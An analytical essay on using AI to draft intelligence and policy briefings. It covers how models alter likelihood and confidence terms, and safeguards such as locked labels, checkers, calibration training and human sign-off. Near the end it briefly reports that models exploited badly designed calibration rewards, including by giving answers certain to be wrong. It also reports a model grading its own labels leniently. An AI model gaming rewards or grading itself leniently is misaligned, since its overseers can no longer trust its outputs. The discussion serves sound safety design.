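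Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further, reporting that the AI wrote the report "without human involvement" and that the coworkers will be in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Neither article quotes Ellis as saying that nobody chose the sources, edited the draft or reviewed it. "Used AI to generate" could describe a report that an analyst planned and corrected, so Semafor's headline may slightly overstate the AI's role.

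Neither account specifies the report's subject, its intended readers, or whether it used ICD 203's likelihood terms. If it was a digest of foreign news, it may have contained no estimates, in which case those terms would hardly have mattered. It's also unclear which standards the coworkers will check. ICD 203 has nine tradecraft standards, and checking that every claim has a source is much easier than checking that "likely" is the right word.

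The CIA doesn't intend to settle all such questions before adopting AI. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency can't wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

### What the AI directive requires

US intelligence agencies have a separate directive on AI, ODNI's ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence*. Where relevant, they must design and deploy AI so that their staff can meet analytic standards, including those in ICD 203. The duty to meet those standards therefore falls on the analyst. A tool that changed "very likely" to "likely" in a draft would not clearly break the rule, provided the analyst could see and reverse the change. Staff remain accountable for any analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge or reject its recommendations.

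Agencies must also tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. A watermark shows that a model was involved, but not whether the model or the analyst chose the word "likely". Knowing who chose it would be more useful to a reader deciding how much to rely on the word.

Most of ICD 505 does not apply to free public tools that staff use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. Most of its rules may therefore not cover an analyst who polishes an unclassified paragraph in a free chatbot, although ICD 203 would still apply to the finished product. ICD 505 builds on a White House memorandum from October 2024, and the current administration may have changed parts of that memorandum since.

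### Confidence levels without a common definition

Software can compare a likelihood term with ICD 203's bands, but it has no equivalent table for confidence. According to a National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI (2024), the 2007 version of ICD 203 "did not define confidence levels". Most agencies adopted the same three labels, high, moderate and low, but disagreed about how to assign them. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysis relied on, how difficult the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them.

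These criteria can lead to different labels for the same judgment. Suppose two good sources report that a country is moving missiles, but the country has a history of staging decoys. An agency that looks mainly at sourcing might have high confidence that the missiles are moving, while one that allows for deception might have only moderate confidence. Training data that included both agencies' products would pair similar evidence with different labels, and might not explain why.

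In 2013, after senior readers complained about statements that mixed likelihood with confidence, ODNI deputy director Robert Cardillo ordered the most prominent products to put the two in separate statements. The 2015 version of ICD 203 extended this requirement to all the agencies. The paper, which uses information up to April 2019, reports that the disagreements continued and that agencies were still issuing new or revised guidance in December 2018.

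It also finds that analysts appear to default to "moderate" for most products. This would make a drafting model look better than it is, because a model that always wrote "moderate" would usually match the analysts. Similarly, always answering "high" did well in one of the tests on IPCC labels.

A check of wording alone would miss some nonsensical judgments, as two invented examples in the paper show. In the first, Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia tomorrow, and the analysts have moderate confidence in this judgment. In the second, Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade, and they have low confidence. The paper calls the first plausible and the second nonsensical, because weak evidence can't support near-certainty. The second would still pass the check because it uses approved terms and states likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. To catch it, a program would need a rule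 about which combinations make sense, and the agencies would have to agree on that rule.

The paper sets out four options: improve the guidance on confidence levels, rework the concept, replace it or do nothing. Any of the first three would make the labels that an AI tool learned from older products out of date.

### The 1976 trial of percentages

Stating uncertainty in numbers avoids disputed words, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried this fifty years ago. In *If the Weatherman Can*, a history in the CIA's journal, Marchio (2014) traces the trial to Pentagon officials who disliked phrases such as "it is believed". Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency in May 1976, recalled thinking that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too.

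From January 1976, analysts added two ratings to judgments in some DIA products. A percentage gave the probability that the judgment was valid, and a letter from A (high) to C (low) gave the analysts' confidence in the source material. The agency then surveyed 750 readers of one product, its Defense Intelligence Notices, and 128 replied. They had little enthusiasm for the letters, but most favored the percentages, which they said made them more confident in the DIA's judgments.

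Only 17% of the readers answered, and those with strong opinions were probably more likely to, so this is weak evidence of general demand. It also doesn't show that the percentages were accurate. A precise-looking number could have made readers more confident even if it was wrong, and the same risk applies when a model writes "about 70%".

In July, the DIA extended the percentages to all major judgments in the notices and dropped the letters. The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no definitive explanation for its end, but several of its backers had left by then. In a 1977 study, none of the 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed mentioned the numerical scales as an example to follow. Some analysts worried that a percentage would make a hunch look precise.

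Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote some of the notices, blamed insufficient training in some cases and a failure to keep consistent track of which judgments proved accurate. Without a record of outcomes, an agency can't measure the calibration of its analysts or of an AI model. Keeping that record may be a better first use of AI than drafting, because a mistake in the record would not go straight into a briefing.

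An archive that covers these decades contains several incompatible ways of expressing probability. Most of the examples below come from Marchio's history.

| Period | Products | How they expressed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | DIA estimates | Kent's chart, with "probable" at about 63–87% |
| 1976 to at least 1977 | DIA notices | Percentages |
| 1983 | National estimate on the Soviet space program | Five steps, from "very low" (under 10%) to "very high" (over 90%) |
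| 1992–1994 | At least four national estimates | Betting odds or percentages |
| From 2005 | National Intelligence Council estimates | An ordered list of terms, with "likely" meaning better than even |
| From 2015 | Products under ICD 203 | Seven bands, with "probable" at 55–80% |

An 85% chance was "probable" on Kent's chart but is "highly probable" under ICD 203. A model trained on an agency's whole archive, or allowed to retrieve old products as examples, could therefore mix up the two scales even if it used only the agency's own writing. Recording which definitions applied to each product would help, but only if the analysts followed them.

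### Seven bands or four

Analysts mostly don't follow the current definitions, according to a former analyst's opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*. The author, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, recalls that only "a tiny percentage" used the ICD 203 framework, and says analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely" because those words work better than specific percentages.

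This is one person's recollection, and "used the framework" is ambiguous. "Likely" and "unlikely" are both ICD 203 terms, so an analyst who writes them may be following the directive without giving any numbers. The article also describes a judgment as "likely, and more than probable", although ICD 203 assigns "likely" and "probable" the same probability range. If an experienced analyst treats them as different strengths, many of the documents a model would learn from may do the same.

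The author proposes replacing the seven bands with four, partly because the present scale is said to make analysts think in steps of five percentage points. That is mostly wrong, because only the two outermost bands are that narrow, and the two widest span 25 points each. But a scale with fewer bands would be easier for people and models to apply.

A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose that true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a drafter's estimate is off by *e* points. Each boundary between bands then catches an error in *e* cases out of 100, provided that the boundaries are at least *e* points apart and at least *e* points from the ends. With *b* boundaries, the chance of choosing the wrong band is

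P(wrong band) = b × e ÷ 100

ICD 203 has six boundaries between bands, so a five-point error gives the wrong band 30% of the time. A scale with four bands has three boundaries, which halves the figure to 15% but gives the reader less detail. The author recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely" and thinks the customer did not need the distinction. However, a 60% chance of an attack may call for quite different preparations than a 90% chance.

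The article's text gives a band only for "possible", which it sets at 30% to 50%. An agency that adopted this band would have to keep models from using their default meaning of the word, which on average lies just above that range. When the author gave ChatGPT the proposed scale and asked how likely a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine was, it answered "Possible (30–50%)". This single answer shows that a model can use a term with its new band when the definition is in the prompt, but not that it would do so reliably or that the estimate was good.

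### What researchers have tested

Public research on whether AI can meet ICD 203 is thin, and little of it concerns uncertainty. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, considers two of the directive's nine standards. Standard 3 requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments, and Standard 4 requires them to analyze alternatives. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, chose these two because they seemed easier to test with a simple tool and a sample of data. McMahon's plan did not include Standard 2, which covers uncertainty.

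The report sets criteria for an experiment but gives no results. To meet standard 3, a tool would have to cite its sources, mark direct quotations and separate facts from interpretation. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and then pulled over. Summarizing this only as driving "evasively" replaces three observations with a judgment. The tool should list the observations and then explain, with a source, why they might indicate an attempt to avoid surveillance.

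The same criteria could apply to standard 2. A tool that wrote "the suspect was very likely trying to avoid surveillance" would have to show the basis for its 80% to 95% estimate and lower the estimate if a new report showed that someone else had been driving. McMahon already asks that a tool's assumptions change with new information, so a test could add or remove one piece of evidence and check whether the likelihood term changed in the right direction. This would be more informative than checking whether the term was on the official list.

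McMahon also recommends adding a passage on generative AI to ICD 203. The passage would require analysts to rely on their independent judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.

In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit asks how anyone could verify that language models meet ICD 203's requirements for objectivity, political independence and traceable sources. It does not answer the question, but points out that the same input can produce different outputs and that models may invent sources. The unit does not list uncertainty among these requirements, although varying outputs are a problem there too. If a model wrote "likely" on one run and "very likely" on the next from the same evidence, at least one of the two products would usually be wrong.

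*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) is a broader review of 74 studies on AI in open-source intelligence, which uses publicly or commercially available information. Most of the studies dealt with collecting and analyzing material, and the review describes verification, reporting, dissemination and decision support as "systematically underexplored". More than twenty studies named hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as a concern. Only one measured its rate in a complete open-source intelligence system, and the resulting figure of 4% came from favorable conditions that others could not reproduce.

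Models' results also depended heavily on the type of test. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, GPT-4o scored 91%, while human experts averaged 72%. When another study tested models on an analyst's workflow, from sorting reports to drafting an assessment, none wrote reports that analysts would accept. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably do better on both tests. But a high score on knowledge questions would still be poor evidence that a model can write a sound key judgment.

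Palmieri and colleagues conclude that, for now, models should support collection and sorting while analysts keep responsibility for verification and reporting. The CIA's plan to have AI help draft key judgments goes beyond that. Classified evaluations may well exist, but outsiders can't use them to judge whether the plan is safe.

### Persuasive drafts and tireless checkers

Making analysts responsible for the final text works only if they examine the draft critically. A model's prose can sound authoritative even when the evidence is weak, and analysts may give it too much weight, especially when they are short of time. Analysts who start from a draft also see the question already framed and the main arguments already selected before they have thought about either. An analyst who would have written "roughly even chance" from the raw reports might read "likely" in a fluent paragraph and see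 no reason to change it.

Studies of other office workers give this worry some support. McMahon cites research from 2022 and 2023 in which AI tools improved some people's work, while others relied on the tools too heavily, and many let the tool's judgment replace their own. Today's tools are much better and make fewer mistakes, but people may also check them less.

Software could also help by applying the scale more evenly than editors do. ODNI's *ICD 203* requires each agency to evaluate its products against the standards, which depends on people interpreting the standards alike. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identify consistent use of the standards as one of three assumptions behind the directive. The directive also strongly discourages mixing its two sets of terms, such as by using "highly probable" alongside "unlikely". A tired editor may miss this,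 but a program would flag it every time.

The trouble is that a program does best on the parts of the standard that matter least.

| Requirement in ICD 203 | What a program can easily find | What takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Express likelihood with a listed term | A missing or unlisted term | Whether the evidence supports the probability |
| Avoid mixing the two sets of terms | "Probable" and "likely" in one product | Whether the writer meant them to differ |
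| Keep likelihood and confidence in separate sentences | Both in one sentence | Whether the confidence level is right |
| Explain the basis for confidence | A missing explanation | Whether the explanation is any good |

Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, describes how a tired or bored human rater may look for superficial signs that a product meets a standard and end up "rewarding form rather than substance". On standard 3, for example, the rater might give credit for any attempt to separate information from judgments without checking whether the analyst had separated them properly. A program that checked wording would make the same mistake faster and on every product. Analysts would soon learn which phrases passed, and developers could train a drafting model to produce them.

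That could strengthen the warning in The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* that tradecraft may become a "performative" exercise disconnected from the agencies' mission. The article argues that the standards date from a time when information was scarce and long written reports were the main product. Schlickenmaier's *Software-Defined Intelligence* goes further and calls for radical change in how the agencies work, so that they don't become obsolete. Even if both are right, the agencies still need defined terms, because readers will have less time to ask what "likely" means if software produces more assessments and people read each one more quickly.

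A checking program also needs to recognize which uses of a word are estimates. "The minister's likely successor" may only identify a person, and "a source said an attack was likely" reports someone else's opinion. A language model should handle such cases better than a word search, but its interpretation of the terms may differ from the agency's. If it takes "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the agency's standard specifies, it will repeat that error in every product, whereas different editors' errors would partly cancel out.

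Using the same model to draft and to check would be a particularly weak safeguard, because the model could approve a term for the same bad reason it chose that term. In Lu's tests, GPT-4o gave almost full marks to confidence levels it had chosen itself. An agency would learn more by having analysts assign terms to a sample of judgments without seeing the AI draft, then comparing their choices with the model's.

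### Britain and the yardstick

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the Alan Turing Institute to study how uncertainty in an AI system's output should affect the terms on British officials' probability yardstick. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to fictional AI findings about a threat to an election.

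These officials scrutinized the AI findings much more closely than they would other intelligence and wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret. They generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. Their caution doesn't necessarily ease the worry that people trust AI too much, because they knew that the findings came from AI and that researchers were watching them. The system in the exercise also sorted data into categories. An official who reads a polished paragraph without knowing that a model drafted it may be far less careful.

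Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical information in stages before it reaches a decision-maker:

1. The analyst receives the system's error rates and details of where its training data came from.
2. These reduce to two measures, the system's accuracy and its consistency in the past.
3. The analyst combines the two into one "statistical confidence" rating.
4. That rating helps the analyst choose a yardstick term and write the statement of confidence.

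Ministers shouldn't have to interpret error rates, so some simplification is necessary. But a single rating then feeds both the likelihood and the confidence statement, which makes it easier to confuse the two. "Accuracy" can also hide the figure an analyst needs. Suppose a system that looks for fake social media accounts run by a foreign government catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of genuine accounts. The invented figures below compare its performance on a test set with many fake accounts and in use, where fake accounts are rare.

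| | Test set | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts examined | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fake accounts | 2,500 | 200 |
| Fake accounts flagged | 2,250 | 180 |
| Genuine accounts flagged | 375 | 490 |
| Accounts classified correctly | 94% | 95% |
| Flagged accounts that are fake | 86% | 27% |
| Yardstick term for "this flagged account is fake" | highly likely | unlikely |

The system's accuracy rises slightly, yet the correct term for a flagged account drops from "highly likely" to "unlikely". The system is unchanged, but fake accounts are rarer, so false alarms make up more of the flags. An analyst given only the accuracy figure could follow the yardstick exactly and still use the wrong term.

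Hughes and colleagues recommend that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office responsible for British analytic standards, issue guidance with standard wording for the limits of AI-derived intelligence. The guidance would also explain when to tell decision-makers that AI was used. Participants generally thought that most final reports would need only a statement that analysts had used AI, with technical details available on request. It is unclear whether the office has issued this guidance.

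Language models that draft judgments would be harder to fit into the scheme than systems that flag accounts. Developers know a flagging system's error rates from the start because they can count how many of its flags are correct, but there is no comparable figure when a model writes that a coup is "likely". An agency could build one up by recording hundreds of the model's judgments and their outcomes, the kind of record-keeping that Mathis found missing at the DIA.

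## What a changed word does to a policy briefing, and how to prevent it

Policy staff often combine findings from several institutions, so one briefing can use the same likelihood term with two definitions. In this invented example, a ministry is considering two measures. Each costs 6 million and would prevent a loss of 10 million if a certain event happened. The first is dredging a river in case low water stops barge traffic, an event that an IPCC report calls "likely". The second is adding grain storage in case a neighboring country restricts exports, an event that a US intelligence assessment also calls "likely".

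If the event has probability *p*, a measure prevents an average loss of 10*p* million. Its expected net gain, in millions, is

G = 10p − 6

A measure therefore pays when *p* is above 0.6, assuming that it works perfectly and the ministry cares only about the average result. A ministry that couldn't absorb a loss of 10 million might sensibly act at a lower probability.

| Wording in the briefing | Probability | Net gain (millions) |
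|---|---|---|
| "likely" (IPCC) | 66–100% | +0.6 to +4 |
| "likely" (ICD 203) | 55–80% | −0.5 to +2 |
| "very likely" (ICD 203) | 80–95% | +2 to +3.5 |
| "may" | no band | −6 to +4 |

Dredging is worth the money at every probability in the IPCC's range, but grain storage could make or lose money depending on where the probability falls in the intelligence analysts' range. If a model inflates the analysts' judgment to "very likely", the whole range lies above the break-even threshold, and the briefing implies that storage is worth the money when the analysts had left that open. Inflating the IPCC finding in the same way would overstate the evidence but wouldn't change the decision.

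Grain storage may still be a reasonable bet. If judgments labeled "likely" are spread evenly across the ICD 203 band, only one in five is below 60%, and the average gain is 0.75 million. But a minister who sees "likely" and knows the band has a reason to ask the analysts whether they meant 57% or 78%. Changing the term to "very likely" removes that reason and raises the gain calculated at the midpoint of the band to 2.75 million, which could put grain storage ahead of a better project in the same budget.

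### Merged sources

Confusing the two scales can mislead the ministry even if the model copies both terms correctly. Suppose it writes, "Barge stoppages and export restrictions are both likely." A reader who knows ICD 203 will apply 55–80% to both events and may hesitate over dredging, even though dredging is worth its cost at any probability in the IPCC's 66–100% range, which is the correct one for barge stoppages. A reader who knows the IPCC scale will apply 66–100% to both and approve the grain storage without further scrutiny.

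Even specialists don't reliably know the official meanings of these terms. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025), 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets looked at a chart of suspects and judged how likely each one was to belong to an insurgent group, using terms from the British yardstick and one term from ICD 203. Their interpretations did not fully match the official scales. English was not their first language and the researchers didn't explain the scale, but many readers of a merged briefing would be in the same position.

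Merging can also produce a claim that neither source made. Suppose the ministry loses money only if the barges stop *and* the neighbor restricts exports. If the two events are independent, the probability of both is between about 36% (0.66 × 0.55) and 80% (1.00 × 0.80). If they are not independent, it could be as low as 21%. "Likely" would be a poor summary of either range. Dhami and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to combine verbal probabilities and analysts resorted to guesswork. A drafting tool should keep the two findings separate unless someone has worked out the combined probability.

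### How many claims might change

Suppose the full briefing contains 20 graded claims. Belem and colleagues found that models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims when paraphrasing or summarizing scientific abstracts. At that rate, three to five of the briefing's claims would change, mostly toward greater certainty. If the changes were independent, the chance that all 20 claims kept their original certainty would be less than 4%.

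The rate could well be lower for a briefing. In whole X-ray reports it was 2% to 5%, which would mean at most one changed claim on average. The abstracts also used ordinary hedges instead of defined terms, and many of the changes may have been too small to move a finding into another band. The automatic judge that counted the changes has been tested only to a limited extent on whole documents, with 160 medical rewrites whose certainty was deliberately varied. Its verdicts generally matched the intended direction of change.

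Three to five changed claims is a rough guess, because a briefing may go through several rewrites. Even one changed claim is a problem if nobody knows which of the 20 it is.

### Whether the wording moves readers

Experiments suggest that readers respond to changed wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Participants were more confident when the explanation began with "I am sure" than with "I am somewhat sure", and least confident when it began with "I am not sure".

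Longer explanations also raised participants' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a participant rated a correct answer higher than an incorrect one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and how sure the model was, where guessing would score 0.5. A paragraph of fluent reasoning around an inflated "very likely" could therefore make a reader trust that term more, even if the reasoning adds no evidence.

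Participants chose the model's answer to multiple-choice questions 82% of the time. This was reasonable, because few of them knew the subjects. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. A minister reading about an unfamiliar field similarly has little knowledge to check the wording against.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured changes in belief more directly. They asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. On average, people moved 10.6 points toward the AI's position when the response was hedged, 15.6 when it was plain, and 13.2 when it included assertive phrases such as "undoubtedly". Plain responses also made people switch sides more often than hedged ones did, but assertive responses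 had no significant effect on switching.

The plain version had no hedges and no assertive phrases. Removing a hedge therefore had a larger effect than adding emphasis, so an editor should probably worry more about "may" becoming "is" than about "is" becoming "is undoubtedly". The effect may be smaller with official terms, because some of the experiment's hedges, such as "I'm not sure", are much weaker than "likely". The AI was also always right in the fact-checking half, so the firmer wording there moved people toward the truth.

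Belem and colleagues cite this study and *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) as evidence that more confident model output changes beliefs more. This study supports that claim only in part, since its most confident wording did not have the largest effect. *Belief Offloading* is a conceptual paper with no experiment. It defines belief offloading as adopting a belief because of an AI system's output, acting on it and continuing to hold it. An official who read that barge traffic "will" stop, approved the dredging and still believed the claim a year later would fit the definition. How often this happens is unknown.

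### Giving the model the scale

The simplest safeguard is to paste the official definitions into the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to rely on its default meanings. For a briefing that merges two sources with different definitions, the prompt would need both sets and a note of which source uses which. Including the definitions should help most when the model has to choose or interpret a term.

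In the closest published test, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), nine models chose among seven of the IPCC's likelihood terms. Each prompt presented 100 simulated probabilities, clustered around a value between 5% and 95%, as a forecast of, for example, a flood or a drug reaction. The models generally gave the same answer when asked again, but they did not reliably choose terms for higher likelihood when the probabilities were higher. Giving them the central value directly reduced the topic's effect on their choice of term but didn't solve the problem.

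The models did much worse at describing how tightly the probabilities clustered, using terms from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". That task was partly unfair, because some neighboring cases differed in spread by only about 8%, roughly the error in estimating a spread from 100 values. But the models still did poorly when the researchers supplied the underlying figure.

The prompt apparently listed the IPCC's terms without their probability ranges, and the scoring checked only the terms' order. A model that switched from "unlikely" to "likely" at 50% would have kept the order and still misapplied the IPCC scale. Six of the nine models were also small open ones. A large current model given the full table might do much better, so the table is worth including, but it shouldn't be the only protection. Telling the model to preserve certainty isn't enough either, since about 40% of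 rewritten findings still changed under that instruction.

### Locking the labels

A safer approach is to keep the model from writing the term. Before drafting, a program stores each claim in a record with its likelihood term, confidence level and institution. The model writes a placeholder, such as CLAIM-07, where the claim belongs, and the program replaces the placeholder with the stored text.

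A locked field can contain only the source's term, whereas a menu of approved terms would let a model replace "likely" with "very likely". In the experiment by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, software blocked any output that wasn't on the list. Nearly every answer was valid, but the models still chose badly from the list.

The program should lock the claim along with its label. If it locked only the word "unlikely", the model could attach it to the wrong half of a sentence and reverse the meaning. The model could also drop a condition such as "under high emissions", leaving the right term on a broader claim.

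Locked sentences make the prose stiff and, like a chatbot's verbatim quotations, don't stop the model from overstating a finding in the text around them. There appears to be no published trial of locked fields in policy briefings. The mechanism is simple enough for engineers to test most of it without one, but a trial is needed to find out how readers react to the surrounding text.

### Printing the range beside the word

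If the briefing included ranges, it would have "likely (IPCC, 66–100%)" for the barges and "likely (US intelligence, 55–80%)" for the grain. The reader could see that "likely" has a different meaning in each case and that only the second range includes probabilities below 60%.

Printed ranges helped readers somewhat in experiments by Budescu and colleagues, but Dhami and colleagues write that assigning ranges to words has been largely ineffective at fixing their meaning, because people can't easily suppress their own meanings. Both views can be right if a range works mainly when it is in the sentence rather than in a separate table. However, the Budescu experiments gave readers only one scale, and two ranges for "likely" on the same page might alert some readers and confuse others.

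A printed range also gives editors something to check the word against. If a model changes the word to "very likely" but leaves "55–80%" after it, even a simple program can spot the mismatch.

### Comparing each claim with its source

A program can also compare the finished draft with the sources, as it could with GRADE's template sentences. In a merged briefing, it should check that each term is attributed to the right institution. The comparison is exact for defined terms. Finding the sentence that matches each source claim is harder, because a model may have split, merged or omitted claims. Numbering the claims before drafting would solve much of this problem.

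Checking ordinary hedges requires a judgment about meaning. In a controlled test of single sentences, an early version of the judge used by Belem and colleagues caught 95% of deliberate changes in certainty and wrongly flagged 13% of unchanged pairs. A checker with the same accuracy would raise about six flags if four of the 20 claims had changed, and four of the flags would be correct. If only one claim had changed, it would raise three or four flags, most of them false. Either list is short enough for an editor to check. Subtle changes would be harder to catch than the deliberate ones in the test.

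*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a small model that needs less computing and gives each sentence a confidence score. A program could use it to score the source and the draft, then flag large differences. One of the model's training sets used only five levels, 0.25 apart, which is too coarse to separate neighboring ICD 203 bands. The model also scores words by their everyday meaning, so it would treat "likely" the same way for both institutions.

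Belem and colleagues suggest having the model draft several versions and using a checker to reject any that change the certainty. They haven't tested this, and it would work only if the checker was good at judging the kinds of versions the model tends to write.

### Training models to choose the right word

Developers can also train models to match their words to their uncertainty, but nearly all of this research concerns the model's *own* uncertainty. Suppose a ministry asks a model ten times what the IPCC concluded about stoppages in barge traffic, and it answers "likely" every time. The model is consistent about what the report contains, but the stoppages still have a probability of 66–100%. A model that based its wording on its own consistency might write that they are "certain".

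Models need help expressing their own uncertainty. In Duan and colleagues' analysis of GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions, the value fitted to "likely" was 0.997 and the value for "highly likely" was 0.008. The reversal may be this extreme partly because the model rarely used one of the phrases.

One training method is Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. It builds training examples from the model's own answers:

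1. The model answers a question, and the researchers sample several other answers to the same question.
2. A program separates the answer into individual claims. The researchers skipped this step in their experiments because nearly all the answers contained only one.
3. For each claim, another model works out the share of the other answers that don't contradict it. If six out of nine don't, the model's confidence in the claim is 0.67.
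4. A table converts this number into a phrase. A confidence of 0.67 becomes "likely".
5. A language model works the phrase into the answer. The researchers repeat the process for thousands of questions and train the original model on the results.

They then scored how closely the certainty expressed in an answer matched the model's confidence, averaging across confidence levels. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means the words are unrelated to the confidence. OLMo 2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 before training and 0.78 afterwards. Without training, asking it to express uncertainty produced a score of only 0.58. Its accuracy on three sets of questions fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

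This training doesn't ensure that a model is right. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, it learns to call that answer "certain". The method's table uses "likely" for 55–70%, "very likely" for 80–90% and "certain" for anything above 90%, so a 95% probability would be "certain" here but "very likely" or "extremely likely" for the IPCC. The researchers got a similar score (0.80) with a different list of phrases, which suggests that a model could learn an official table too.

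A newer method makes the table easier to replace. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first train a model to put a number on its confidence in each sentence. The training rewards numbers that match how consistent the model's answers are, and gives good responses extra weight when the model also predicts how well its numbers match. A second model then rewrites the text with hedges that fit the numbers. They report improvements of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, and that the benefits carried over to other tasks even though they trained on a single dataset.

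Because the stages are separate, an agency could in principle put ICD 203's table into the second stage without retraining the first. But Liu and colleagues designed the rewriting to sound natural and vary its hedges, and a fixed vocabulary is meant to prevent that variation.

Both methods aim to make a model's words consistent with its repeated answers, while others aim for calibration. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's confidence using a record of which answers were correct, look up hedges that convey the adjusted level, and have a model rewrite the answer with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on question sets similar to those used for the adjustment.

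Training can also reward calibration directly. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence the model states. The model's average score is highest when it states its actual chance of being correct. If that chance is 70%, it scores 0.49 on average by stating 70%, 0.45 by stating 50%, and 0.40 by stating 100%.

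The balance between the two parts matters. If a correct answer earned only half a point, a model with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.06 by trying and stating 30%. It would score higher, at zero, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models did exploit badly designed rewards, and that they lost accuracy mainly on harder questions.

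All these methods could improve a model that makes its own forecasts, if the results hold beyond questions with known answers. They don't address the problem in the ministry's briefing, where the analysts have already chosen "likely". A model trained to express its own doubts might add a hedge to their judgment or replace it. Anyone using such a model for drafting should test it on source texts first.

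### Human sign-off

The last safeguard is a person who approves the briefing. That person can notice that a recommendation overstates a finding or that two sources don't belong in the same sentence. Approval is also the only safeguard here that leaves someone accountable if the grain storage turns out to be a waste of money.

But people don't reliably notice when a text has become more or less certain. People who compared pairs of texts for Belem and colleagues often disagreed about which was more certain. An expert editor with the sources at hand should do better, but an editor in a hurry might not open them.

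An editor who reads only the finished briefing can't see that "very likely" was "likely" in the source, since both make sense. The approval screen should therefore show each source claim next to its version in the draft, with the terms highlighted and any flags from the checker. Comparing 20 pairs of defined terms is far easier than deciding whether free prose sounds too confident. A ministry could check whether editors make these comparisons by planting a few altered terms in test briefings and counting how many the editors miss.

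The editor also needs to know the decision threshold. The exact probability within the IPCC's band doesn't affect whether the dredging pays, but it does affect whether the grain storage pays. For the grain storage, the most useful thing the editor can do is call the analysts and ask whether their estimate is above or below 60%.
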